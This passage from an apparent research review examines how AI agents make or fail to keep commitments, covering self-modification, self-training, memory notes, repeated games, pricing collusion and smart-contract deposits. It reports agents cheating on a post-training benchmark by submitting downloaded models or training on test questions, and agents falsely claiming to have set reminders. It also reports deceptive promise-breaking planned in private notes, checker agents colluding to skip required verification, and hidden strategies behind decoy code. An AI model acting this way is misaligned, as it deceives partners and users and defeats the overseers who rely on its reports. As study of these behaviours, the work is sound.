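Verification is easier in the laboratory than it would be in a negotiation. Zhang and colleagues keep a complete record of which agent made which change, so an outsider with that record could trace how the final agent developed. In a negotiation, the chair supplier would also need to know that the company was running that agent and not an earlier one.

Later systems give agents more control. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task, without waiting for a selection program to compare versions. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, in which the agent can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. Commercial products have moved in the same direction, though people still review the changes. According to *Reflections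 on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026), Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code has written much of the code for its own later versions.

Giving an agent more control over its own modification may leave others with less assurance about it. Perrier (2026) argued in *Deconstructing Superintelligence* that a system can modify itself in an orderly way only if something stays outside the modification. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the set of tests stays outside. In Perrier's algebra, *U* is the update and *Π* is an operation that picks out some property of the system. The update preserves the property if *UΠ* = *ΠU*, meaning the order of the operations doesn't matter. If the agent can also rewrite the tests for that property, there may be no property that every later version is certain to share.

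For the chair supplier, the relevant property would be "will place the second order in March". With ordinary software, people outside the program use version records and signed statements of what is running to establish that an updated version is still the same product. An agent that could rewrite all of this evidence would have more power over itself, but others would have less reason to rely on its promises. Outsiders can also tamper with a self-modifying agent, and Roesner and Kohno found that the effects can survive later rounds of self-improvement.

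### Models that write their own training data

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, gave models a part in changing their own weights. Their method, SEAL, has the model write a "self-edit", which is training data for itself, sometimes with settings for the training run. In one experiment, a model with about 7 billion weights had to absorb facts from short passages:

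1. The model reads a passage and writes several self-edits, each a list of statements that follow from it.
2. For each self-edit, a training program updates a separate copy of the model.
3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The program trains the original model to write more self-edits like the one that helped most.

Without any update, the model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training it on the passage alone raised accuracy only to 33.5%. Training it on self-edits raised accuracy to 39.7% before the model had practised writing them and to 47.0% after two rounds of practice. Training it on text written by GPT-4.1, a much more capable model, raised accuracy to 46.3%.

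In a second experiment, a smaller model chose the settings for its own training on visual puzzles. After practice, 29 of its 40 self-edits led to a correct answer, compared with 8 of 40 before. Zweiger and colleagues had picked puzzles that a model of this size could solve with the right settings, so the result measures how well the model chose settings rather than how well it solves visual puzzles in general.

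In SEAL, the model chooses what to learn from, and the training program works out how to change the weights. The model never reads its own weights, which would not fit in its context. It could write a thousand examples of a buyer keeping promises, but it would have to test the result to find out what it had learned, whereas Omohundro's AI could add a term to its goals and know what it had added.

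The model also doesn't decide when to train or whether an update counts as a success. The researchers supply the passages, the questions and the computers. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up, observes that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that rewrites the scaffold. In practice, both projects let the model choose only training data and settings, and a fixed procedure carries out the update.

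These changes are easy to lose. SEAL trains a small add-on and leaves the model's original weights unchanged, so whoever runs the model can remove the add-on. Zweiger and colleagues also found that a model updated on one passage after another gradually got worse at questions about the earlier ones. An agent that had trained itself to keep a promise might therefore weaken that training by later learning something unrelated.

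An outsider with the original weights, the self-edit and the settings could repeat the training and check that it produced much the same model. This would confirm how the model was made, but not whether it would keep a commitment that it would gain more by breaking, because nobody can read that from the weights.

Zweiger and colleagues suggest that future agents could write a self-edit after an interaction and update their weights with it. This would bring SEAL closer to the early idea of self-modification, since an agent could make a promise and then train itself to keep it. But someone would still have to allow the agent to start the training.

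### Agents that train other models

Post-training is the stage of development that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can do it without help. Each agent got a small raw model, a test to improve it on, an internet connection and ten hours on one high-end processor. The agent had to find its own data, write its own training code and submit a finished model. The study paired each of four raw models with each of seven tests, ranging from school mathematics to medical advice, for 28 combinations.

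The best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, reached an average score of 23.2%. The raw models scored 7.5%, and their developers' post-trained versions scored 51.1%. Raw models often fail by answering in the wrong format, and showing them a few worked examples raised their score to 18.1%, so the agent's gain over 7.5% is less impressive than it looks. But agents sometimes beat the developers on a narrow task. One trained Google's Gemma 3 4B to make 89% of its requests to software tools correctly, compared with 67% for Google's own version, which also had to be good at many other things.

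Scores rose quickly during 2026. *TrainExplorer* (2026), published in November, reports 39.0% for a team of agents that choose methods from a library of over 300 research papers and change one part of the training at a time to see what helps. The same language model scored 31.7% in a general-purpose coding scaffold. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) instead generates practice tasks so that a model can learn the skill of post-training rather than rely on an elaborate scaffold.

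None of these agents changes itself. To do that, an agent would have to hand its job to the model it had trained, much as the AIs in Freeman's proposal hand everything to a new machine. The agent has considerable control over the model it trains, since it chooses the data and the method, and in PostTrainBench it also chooses which version to submit. But people decide whether to use the result, and they can still use the raw model if they don't like it.

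The experiments also show that it can be hard to confirm where a model came from, even for researchers who set up the experiment and supplied the raw model. Some agents downloaded a finished model and submitted it as their own work, and others trained on the test questions. Rank and colleagues use another language model to detect this cheating, and a run that fails the check gets the raw model's score.

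### Retraining a copy from public weights

These results suggest that lack of skill is no longer the main obstacle to an agent retraining itself. In one PostTrainBench run, Claude Opus 4.5 spent over nine hours training a raw model that had solved none of the programming problems in a first trial, and raised the model's score to 37%. The run cost $4.62 in model fees, plus up to about $30 for the processor. The agents in these tests trained much smaller models than the ones they ran on, and retraining a large model takes far more computing power, but the method doesn't depend on which model's weights the agent is training.

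Suppose the chair-buying agent runs on a model with public weights, on its company's own computers. With access to the model file and enough processors, it could write examples of a buyer that keeps its promises to suppliers, train a copy of itself on them, and set the scaffold to use the copy. The agent could change itself this way only for as long as the company allowed each of these steps.

The unmodified model would also still exist. The company could go back to it, and so could the agent if it kept the same access. The agent couldn't prevent this by deleting the company's copy, because anyone can download the model again. A developer that keeps its weights private could delete every copy, but the supplier would have to trust that it had.

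No published study appears to have tested self-training as a commitment device. Such a study would need a second party whose choice depended on whether the first had retrained itself. In the threat game, for example, one agent could train itself to punish refusals, and another could inspect the evidence of that training and decide whether to comply. The study would also need threateners that only pretended to have retrained. If targets complied equally often with both kinds of threatener, actual retraining would have made the threat no more effective than pretending.

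### Why an AI might leave its goals alone

An AI that could retrain itself might not want to. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) applies a familiar argument about AI risk to AIs themselves. People have reason to fear a more capable AI because it may have different goals and be better at achieving them. An AI considering building an improved version of itself has the same reason to fear that version.

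Salib gave two reasons why an AI may not be able to avoid this by giving its successor the same goal. First, a copied goal can make the two AIs rivals. If each values only the paperclips it makes itself, they will compete for metal. Second, even if both train on the same measure of success, they may learn to value different things. An AI that earned its rewards by bending wire into paperclips might come to value bending, while its successor discovers that casting is more efficient and comes to value casting. The successor would make more paperclips, but the original AI would see it as a failure.

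Salib pointed to a real case of an AI learning the wrong goal. Researchers trained an AI to open chests that each needed a key, in a setting where keys were scarce. When they moved it to a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, even though the spare keys were useless. It had learned to value collecting keys. An AI can't solve this problem by copying its actual goals into its successor, because they are spread across billions of weights that nobody knows how to interpret.

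He expected AIs to recognise this danger before they could improve themselves or reliably pass on their goals. AIs of roughly human ability would therefore want to stop improving until they could pass on their goals reliably. Agents in PostTrainBench readily train other models, but this is weak evidence against his view, because they are following instructions and the small models they produce don't threaten them.

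Salib was writing about self-improvement, though an AI can bind itself without becoming more capable. A version that differs only in keeping its promises is less dangerous to the original than a more capable one with unknown goals. But a model that trains itself to punish refusals in the threat game might still learn the wrong thing, such as valuing punishment in general or treating every disagreement as a refusal. The most it can gain from the threat is 4, so if damaged goals would lower its payoff by 100, a 4% chance of damage would cancel the gain.

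An AI might still take the risk if the alternative were worse, like the paperclip maximiser that expects its programmers to switch it off. It might also prefer to edit its scaffold, because adding a line of code that blocks payments above $5,500 is unlikely to change the model's learned goals. But anyone with access to the scaffold can delete that line.

Salib also thought that AIs could resist improvement together, even if each was tempted to get ahead, and suggested that they might coordinate by showing one another their code. This fits awkwardly with the rest of his argument, because if an AI can't read its own goals well enough to copy them, another AI will struggle to read them well enough to trust them. Salib acknowledged in a footnote that this could be a hard problem. His other suggestions, that exact copies can predict one another and that the first AIs able to improve themselves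 may be few, depend less on reading code. An AI that learned to read and copy its goals would have much less to fear from changing them, and would be better able to show others what it had changed.

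## 2024 to 2026: promises, memory and repeated dealings

An agent that can't bind itself by changing its weights or code can still make a promise, write it down and expect to deal with the same partner again. None of this stops the agent from breaking its promise, but it may affect what the agent does and what others expect of it.

### Promises the agent cannot carry out

A partner has to consider whether an agent can keep a promise before considering whether it will want to. Tang and colleagues define an "empty commitment" as a promise to act after the current turn when nothing in the agent's tools or runtime can carry out the action. A turn is everything the agent does between receiving a message and handing control back to the user. A promise can be empty because the agent lacks the right tool ("I'll email you the summary", with no access to email), because it won't be running at the time,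 or because it depends on someone the agent can't instruct ("a colleague will call you back"). Whether a promise is empty depends on the agent's configuration when it makes the promise, so software can detect an empty commitment from a single reply.

The test used 293 requests that invite such promises. Some asked for a reminder, for example to pay the rent tomorrow. Others asked the agent to watch for an event, arrange a callback, deliver something later or remember a fact for next time. Four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters answered every request in five set-ups. The table shows how often they failed when their instructions did not include any information about what they could do between messages.

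| Set-up | What the agent has | Failed replies |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | Only the conversation | 45.9% |
| Basic tools | A clock, a calculator and document search | 32.8% |
| Scheduler | Basic tools, plus scheduled tasks and reminders | 14.8% |
| Memory | Basic tools, plus notes that last between conversations | 28.8% |
| Human help | Basic tools, plus requests to a human team | 23.7% |

With no tools, 37.2% of replies contained an empty commitment and another 8.7% falsely reported that the agent had already acted, for example by setting a reminder. Most of the rest honestly declined. The scheduler probably helped most because it could fully serve 193 of the 293 requests, while memory could fully serve only 50. Even with memory available, 10.4% of replies falsely reported an action, typically that the agent had saved a preference when it had saved nothing.

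When it had no tools, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, a much more capable model, failed in only 4.4% of its replies, mainly because it told users what it couldn't do. The comparison is rough, because GPT-6.1 Sol also judged all the replies, including its own. It judged the smaller models strictly, and their failure rate with no tools could be as low as 31.5% if every failure that human reviewers would dispute is counted as a success. Tang and colleagues wrote about half of the requests from templates, and these produced failures about twice as often as the requests taken from real voice-assistant commands.

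An agent can also fail to keep a promise that it was able to keep. For example, an agent with a scheduler can promise a reminder at 9 am, but it has to create the reminder before its turn ends, or nothing will prompt it to act at 9. Tang and colleagues call a promise "anchored" if the agent makes the necessary tool call in the same turn. Excluding replies that mainly asked for a missing detail, the small models with a scheduler failed to anchor 7.6% of the promises that needed a call, and with memory they failed to anchor 8.6%. GPT-6.1 Sol with a scheduler failed to anchor 1.2%.

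When the small models had no tools, telling them the facts about their runtime cut their failure rate from 45.9% to 25.0%, but it made no difference when they had a scheduler. Checking each reply and making the model rewrite the bad ones worked better, cutting the failure rate by 42.5 percentage points with no tools and 12.5 with a scheduler. But the model only withdraws the promise when it rewrites a reply, and still doesn't call the tool.

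If the chair-buying agent promises a second order in March, it can back up the promise by scheduling a task for that month. Scheduling the task is necessary but doesn't make the promise binding. The company can cancel the task, or the agent may find a cheaper supplier when the task runs and decide not to order.

### Promises that it pays to break

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, studied promises that a model could keep but would often gain by breaking. They tested nine models in six games, each played once by three to five players. In the public goods game, for example, each player has five tokens and decides how many to put into a pool, which grows by half before the players share it equally. With three players, someone who promises all five tokens gains 2.5 tokens by keeping them instead, and each of the others loses 2.5.

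Each model received a prompt listing its own and the others' announcements, then stated what it would actually do. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios on average, with rates from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

Some of these departures were harmless. In the volunteer's dilemma, everyone loses $5 unless at least one player volunteers, and a player who leaves it to others gains $1. If two players have promised to volunteer, one can back out and gain $1 at nobody's expense. Models broke their promises 72.9% of the time when they could gain without making the group worse off, and 38.4% of the time when they could gain only at the group's expense. The lower figure is more relevant to the two traders, because a trader who sends an empty box harms the other.

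The design probably raised both figures. The prompt told the models to maximise their payout, and the researchers had chosen the announcements, so a model might reasonably have treated them as less binding than promises of its own. Shi and colleagues expected models to break their own promises too, and tested this in a follow-up.

In the follow-up, *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play ten rounds of each game. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement of its own choice, saw the others' announcements and then acted. Models broke their announcements much more often in some games than in others. In groups of identical models, the rate ranged from 0% to 61.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, from 15.3% to 96.7% for GPT-5.2 and from 10.2% to 98.6% for Llama 4 Maverick. In the games with the most broken announcements, agents had already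 described the deception in their private plans in more than 90% of cases.

Repeated play made some agents more honest but did not make them cooperate. In the diner's dilemma, five diners split the bill equally. Each gets 3 if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one, but a single diner gains 3.8 by switching to the expensive dish. When Claude and GPT agents played together, about 90% of them at first announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round they were all truthfully announcing the expensive dish, but they still earned only 2 each.

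Llama agents tended to trust announcements and order the cheap dish if the others said they would. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents earned an average of 0.02 per round, while the Claude agents earned 2.62, and the gap lasted for all ten rounds. In all-Llama groups, the agents usually announced the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one, and earned almost 3 each, so a broken announcement isn't always an attempt to exploit someone.

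### Stored notes

An agent might try to strengthen its promises or threats by saving them in persistent memory. If it writes "retaliate if they defect" and the scaffold shows it this note in the next session, the agent becomes more likely to retaliate, although its weights haven't changed.

The note passes the control test if the deployer has given the agent a memory it can write to. It does poorly on permanence because the later run may read the note and decide that retaliating is not worthwhile. The agent, the deployer or a user with access to the memory can also edit or delete the note.

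The note fails the verifiability test because outsiders can't normally see it. The agent could send a partner a copy, but the partner wouldn't know whether the copy was genuine or whether another note cancelled it. A note that reliably made the agent punish refusals could work as a threat only if the target had good evidence that the note existed and would still be there later.

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) found that stored text can strongly influence later behaviour. Pairs of agents checked each other's programming work and were told to accept it only after seeing the complete record of how it was done. The records were at least 2,000 characters long and messages could hold only 200, so the agents could obey the rule only by rejecting everything. But each agent earned 10 points for a correct verdict, and accepting usually earned more points than rejecting. Many pairs began accepting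 each other's work based on a summary.

Once both agents had done this in two episodes, Cahyono saved their history and restarted from it under different conditions. The table shows how often both agents then broke the rule, based on 15 saved histories for each model.

| Change after collusion formed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
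| Agents learn that the reward has stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Each violation costs 10 points, with no explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Reward stops and both memories are wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Because of their history, the agents kept breaking the rule after doing so had stopped benefiting them, and even when it lost them points. A commitment device is meant to have this effect, but these agents had fallen into a habit rather than chosen to bind themselves. The operator could also end the habit by deleting the text or removing its cause. When the agents could send complete records, one agent accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of its colluding partner's work that contained planted faults.

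An append-only memory, which allows new entries but no changes or deletions, would make a note more permanent. Someone other than the deployer would have to hold it, because otherwise the deployer could replace the whole file. Even then, the note could remain on record without affecting the agent, since a later entry could contain an instruction to ignore it, or the scaffold could leave it out of the context.

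If the log were also public, a partner could confirm what the agent had promised, and others could compare that with what it did. Breaking the promise would then damage somebody's reputation. A deposit that the agent forfeits if it breaks its promise would penalize it more directly.

### Meeting again

Repeated dealings can support cooperation without binding commitments. Suppose the two traders play the prisoner's dilemma every month. Each cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever, a strategy that economists call grim trigger. Let *δ* be the weight a trader gives to the next round compared with the present one. This weight is lower if the trader is impatient or there may not be another round.

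A trader who always cooperates gets 3 in every round, which is worth

3 + 3*δ* + 3*δ*² + … = 3 / (1 − *δ*)

A trader who cheats gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth

5 + *δ* + *δ*² + … = 5 + *δ* / (1 − *δ*)

Cooperating is at least as good as cheating when 3 ≥ 5(1 − *δ*) + *δ*, which simplifies to *δ* ≥ 1/2. So cooperation holds if the next round counts at least half as much as the present one. Cheating gains 2 today and loses 2 in every later round. When *δ* is 1/2, the discounted losses add up to 2, equal to the gain.

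The traders can carry out the punishment without binding themselves to it. If A expects B to defect from now on, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating, so it defects willingly. The threatener in the one-off game, by contrast, makes itself worse off by punishing. But after a breach, both traders would do better to forgive each other and return to 3 each than to go on getting 1. If they expect to forgive each other quickly, the punishment deters less.

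Cooperation also breaks down if the traders know which round is the last. Both will cheat in that round because they can't be punished later. Since they will cheat in the last round whatever happens, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because two traders who always cheat are also in equilibrium.

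Repeated dealings can encourage promise-keeping even if a language-model agent is replaced between them, as long as its scaffold keeps a record of past dealings. A company that buys chairs through an agent may want to deal with the same supplier next year, whichever model it is using by then. The company therefore has a reason to keep this year's promises, and the reputation at stake is mostly its own.

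Reputation can support threats as well. Suppose the threatener meets a series of targets who can all see its record. They comply if it has punished every refusal so far, and refuse if it has ever backed down. The threatener loses 1 now by punishing a refusal but gains 4 in each later round, so punishing is worthwhile when 4*δ* / (1 − *δ*) ≥ 1, or *δ* ≥ 0.2. With these payoffs, extortion requires less patience than honest trade.

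*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models respond to such incentives. All six models defected consistently in one-off versions of four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. The paper then compared several ways to encourage cooperation. In one, players met the same partner repeatedly. In another, they met a new partner each round and could see that partner's past behaviour. Because this record alone can make a player who defected to punish a cheat look like a cheat, the models could also see whom their partner had played against and how those players had behaved.

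Cooperation that relied on repeated play fell sharply when players' partners changed. The most effective methods were contracts, which attach payments to particular actions, and mediators, which play on the players' behalf. Both need something outside the agents to carry them out.

### High prices without an agreement

Two competing sellers are in a similar position to the traders. Both profit if they keep their prices high, but each can gain in the short run by undercutting the other. Tacit collusion means keeping prices above the competitive level without an agreement. The standard explanation is that each seller expects the other to retaliate if it cuts its price.

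Language models first did something like this in experiments reported in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024). Two agents running on GPT-4 set prices for 300 rounds. Each saw both prices and its own sales and profits, and left notes for its next round. Their instructions told them to maximise long-run profit and did not suggest cooperating, and they could communicate only through their prices. Prices rose above the competitive level under both prompts tested, and rose further when the prompt stressed profitability than when it mentioned that lower prices usually sell more. In a rerun with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92.

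The notes affected the prices. In 3,024 tests, Fish and colleagues replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This raised its next price by about 5% of the monopoly markup, the gap between the product's cost and the monopoly price. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by about as much. The researchers also erased the agent's other notes, which may explain part of the change.

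But high prices don't prove that anyone would punish a price cut. To test this directly, Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price by 10%, and compared its rival's next move with the rival's move in the original. A seller that cares only about its current profit will match part of the cut, so they counted only a larger response as punishment.

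Of nine pricing agents that worked from instructions alone, only the one running on GPT-5.2 punished its rival. It matched the rival's price cut in full, whereas a seller maximising current profit would have matched about 37% of it. But it reached cartel-like prices in only 2 of 8 sessions. Some of the other agents wrote about price wars without starting one. When their prices were high, it was usually because they followed a crude rule, such as favouring certain numbers whatever the currency. Tran and Yu ran shorter sessions than Fish and colleagues, so the two sets of results don't directly conflict, but they cast doubt on whether fear of punishment explains most of the high prices.

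Training can unintentionally teach a model to punish a rival's price cuts. Tran and Yu trained one small model against a rival that copied its last price, and it learned to keep its price high. They trained another against a rival that often undercut it, and it learned to match the cuts. When paired with copies of themselves, both kinds of model could charge the same high price, about twice their costs, and earn the same profits. However, the models trained against the copying rival ignored price cuts, so undercutting them was profitable. Those trained against the undercutting rival punished cuts well enough to make undercutting unprofitable in four of nine training runs.

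Other experiments fit the theory of repeated games better. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) used prompts to set how much agents cared about future profits. Two patient agents charged 22% more than the competitive price, a patient agent and a short-sighted one charged 10% more, and two short-sighted agents charged roughly the competitive price. When one agent had less data about its rival's past prices, the increase over the competitive price fell to 7%. Prices were 36% above the competitive level with three patient sellers and 3% above it with five.

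The scaffold can matter as much as the model. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which agents that set a price every round after seeing the full price history kept prices high, even in a market where the cheaper seller wins every customer. Agents that saw only summaries and updated their pricing every 25 rounds moved towards competitive prices when they played against copies of themselves. A deployer's choice of scaffold could therefore encourage or discourage collusion unintentionally.

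Tacit collusion does not require a very capable model either. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), agents using a model with 7 billion weights colluded even though they started near the competitive price. Deployers may also strengthen collusion by tuning the agents' instructions for profit. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that this tuning made collusion more stable and that the tuned agents kept colluding in markets with different demand.

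None of these agents edited its goals, read its rival's code or made a binding promise, so preventing self-modification wouldn't prevent collusion. This matters for a company that relies on two AIs to report each other's misconduct. If they work together repeatedly and each can see whether the other has reported it, both may stay silent to avoid retaliation.

The company could try replacing one of the colluding agents, but this may not end the collusion. When Cahyono replaced one agent with a fresh copy of the same model and kept the reward in place, collusion returned within five episodes in 43 of 60 runs. When the replacement was a different model, it returned in 69 of 90 runs. Replacing both agents helped more, but with the reward still in place, 21 of 45 fresh pairs of the same model began colluding within five episodes.

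## 2023 to 2026: smart contracts and other programs that act in the agent's place

An agent that can't rewrite itself can still write a program and let the program make the decision. For example, the chair-buying agent could put money into a program that pays the supplier automatically if the second order doesn't arrive in March. This changes what happens if the order never comes, while the agent's weights and goals stay the same. The supplier only has to understand the program and be sure that it will run, without knowing which model the company uses or whether that model is honest.

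### Language models that submit readable programs

The theory of program equilibrium assumes that players can write programs that analyse each other's code. For a long time this was hard in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which each program received its opponent's code. Attempts to analyse the code failed so badly that the top three places went to programs that ignored it and played at random.

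Language models are much better at reading code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, asked models to predict whether each of 239 human-written programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and renamed the strategies. It was still right 84% of the time when they replaced almost every name in the code with a random string, so it must have followed the logic instead of relying on labels.

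Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had models write programs to play against each other. Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, played both sides. A match in the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as the two traders, went as follows:

1. Each model studies the results so far and its opponent's previous program, describes a strategy in words and turns it into code.
2. Each new program receives the full text of the program it is about to face.
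3. The two programs play ten rounds.
4. The models see the scores and write new programs, until they have done this ten times.

The researchers also used a game in which two players collect coins on a grid. A player gains 1 point for any coin, but the opponent loses 2 points if the coin is the opponent's colour. In both games, the researchers told some agents only to maximise their score, some to do so as cooperatively as possible, and some to mislead their opponents where this would help.

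All three types generally scored highest against cooperative agents. The deceptive agents exploited cooperative ones somewhat, but didn't score much better than their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated populations in which the more successful types spread. In the coin game, the agents that simply maximised their score always took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could become dominant.

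One deceptive agent in the coin game planned to predict its opponent's next move and hide this behind a decoy function that looked like a simple rule. The finished program did predict the opponent's moves but left out the decoy, so a careful reader could have worked out what the program did. A more capable model might hide its intentions better. The programs in the reading test are also an easier case, because they weren't written to fool anyone.

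It is unclear how much the readable code contributed to cooperation. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first match and much less after that. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models settled on simple strategies like tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move. Each match lasted ten rounds, so two such programs can cooperate without reading each other's code. Tennenholtz's theorem is about games played only once, where reading the other program is essential.

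A smaller experiment tested something closer to CliqueBot, which cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked two copies of another model, DeepSeek-V3, which were not allowed to coordinate, to write programs that would cooperate with similar programs. The programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves, which suggests that models can avoid CliqueBot's brittleness. But the instructions recommended starting with cooperation and using tit for tat when in doubt, which may explain much of the result.

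Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, had o4-mini write programs for two players in turn. When writing one player's program, the model read the other's code, tested the new program against it and revised the new program. The programs themselves didn't need to read each other's code. In three small coordination games, the players quickly reached the best possible result. In a harder task, where two players had to meet on a grid to collect food, scores varied widely and fell in the later stages. Both players wanted the same outcome in the small games, so neither had a reason to cheat. The experiment therefore shows that models can use each other's code to coordinate, but doesn't test whether they can use it to make believable promises.

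Glass had players submit strategies in ordinary English instead of code. One player, the dictator, read the other's strategy and either split a sum equally or kept it all, and every player took both roles against every other. Claude Opus 4.6 read both strategies and decided what the dictator's implied. Of nine strategies, the most successful was to share only with players who would share in return. Always sharing came eighth, and always keeping everything came last. The exact ranking may not carry over to other settings, because Glass chose the nine strategies and a payoff formula in which being shared with once made up for sharing about five times.

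Strategies written in English are less brittle than code, because a model can recognise the same idea in different words. But they leave more to the model's judgment. If two players both say "I'll share if you would share with me", their statements are consistent with both sharing and with both taking. FairBot resolves this with a proof, whereas in Glass's game the outcome depends on how the model reads the two documents.

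In all these experiments, the researchers guarantee that the strategy a player shows is the one that decides its moves. *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that outside the laboratory, an agent may be able to hide part of its code or change it after an inspection. Cooperation depends on what the programs can learn about each other. Duclaux and colleagues show that if the programs can learn nothing, the players are effectively back in the original game, where both traders send empty boxes.

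### Contracts that the game enforces

Agents can also agree on a contract and let a program carry it out. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues tested this with six language models in a board game (*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, 2026). Two players cross a grid of red and blue squares and give up a chip of the matching colour for each step. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, so on many boards at least one of them needs the other's help.

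Without a contract, a player could promise to pay for some of the other player's later moves. On average, players failed to keep 32% of these promises. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. Some failures may have been unintentional, because a player could run out of chips.

In one version, the players negotiated over which squares each would pay for. Another model wrote the agreement as a list of squares, and if both players accepted it, the game transferred the chips automatically. A player who didn't have the chips to pay scored zero. In another version, the agreement stayed in ordinary language, and a model decided before each move whether the agreement applied.

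On boards where neither player could finish alone, both finished in 61% of games with no contract, 79% with a contract in code and 46% with one in ordinary language. The ordinary-language contracts covered about as many squares as the coded ones, but players who had them proposed fewer than half as many further trades and often gave the contract as their reason for refusing a trade. They seem to have relied too heavily on a contract that didn't cover everything they needed.

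Tewolde and colleagues found a similar benefit in the prisoner's dilemma and three other games. On a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 means that everyone cooperates, groups of models averaged 0.07 with no help and 0.80 when they could agree on payments tied to their actions. But contracts don't guarantee cooperation, because everyone rejecting the contract and defecting is still an equilibrium.

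A binding contract can also be lopsided. Wyse and colleagues let players agree to transfer points to each other at the end of the game. On boards where only one player needed help, 39% of these contracts gave points to just one side.

### Smart contracts

A smart contract can provide a similar guarantee without a researcher to run the game. It is a program on a blockchain, which is a ledger that many computers store and update together. The program can hold money and send it to others according to fixed rules, without anyone's further consent. *The Fine Print in Smart Contracts* (Gans, 2019) traces the idea to the computer scientist Nick Szabo, who compared it to a vending machine. A customer who puts in the right coins gets the product, and neither side has to trust the other.

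If two agents want to swap digital assets, a smart contract can collect both and then release them together. Neither agent can receive the other's asset without handing over its own, so they don't need to make promises. Gans compares simultaneous exchange to swapping hostages on a bridge. But a program on a blockchain can't mail a parcel or manufacture a chair. For promises about the physical world, it can only change what the agent gains or loses by keeping them. The usual method is a deposit, which the agent gets back if it keeps its promise and loses otherwise.

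A deposit in a smart contract does well on the three tests. An agent can make the deposit itself if its deployer has given it money and permission to spend it. The rules are hard to change once the contract is running, and anyone can read its code and check its balance. The contract also works the same way if the company replaces the model, a change that defeats tests of model identity.

### How large the deposit must be

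Suppose the two traders each deposit an amount *D*, and the contract destroys a trader's deposit if that trader sends an empty box. With *D* = 3, the game becomes:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A defects | 2, 0 | −2, −2 |

Cooperating is now better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Without the deposit, A would gain 2 by defecting if B cooperates and 1 if B defects, so the deposit must be more than 2 to cover both cases.

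Both traders have to make a deposit. If only A made one, A would cooperate, and B would send an empty box and get 5. Tewolde and colleagues mention an earlier proof that one-sided promises of payment don't produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. A smart contract can return the money unless both deposits arrive by a deadline, so neither trader risks anything by depositing first.

If the contract detects a breach only with probability *q*, a cheat expects to lose *qD*, so *qD* must be more than 2. The deposit must then be more than 2.5 if *q* = 0.8, and more than 10 if *q* = 0.2.

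The contract may also take an honest trader's deposit by mistake. If this happens with probability *f*, an honest trader expects to lose *fD*, and the condition becomes (*q* − *f*)*D* > 2. With *q* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.1, the deposit must be more than about 2.9. An honest trader would then lose about 0.3 on average to mistakes, much less than the 2 gained by getting 3 instead of 1. If the contract can't tell honest traders from cheats, *q* equals *f* and no deposit is large enough.

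Gans's model adds the effort of proving that one kept the agreement. The partner challenges the agent with probability *p*, and an honest agent must then spend *z* on evidence. The agent keeps its word when *c* < *p*(*d* − *z*), where *c* is what it would save by cheating and *d* is the penalty. For a trader who would gain 2 by cheating, with *p* = 0.8 and *z* = 0.5, the penalty must be more than 3. If the penalty is larger, the partner can challenge less often. With a penalty of 10.5, it needs to do so only slightly more than one time in five.

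A larger deposit isn't always better, because it ties up money that the agent's principal could use elsewhere, and the principal loses more if the contract makes a mistake.

### Deposits that back threats

A deposit can make a threat believable too. In the threat game, the threatener can put money into a contract that destroys the money if the target refuses and the threatener doesn't punish it. As with Omohundro's revenge term, a penalty of more than 1 is enough, so a target that can read the contract complies, and the threatener gets its deposit back.

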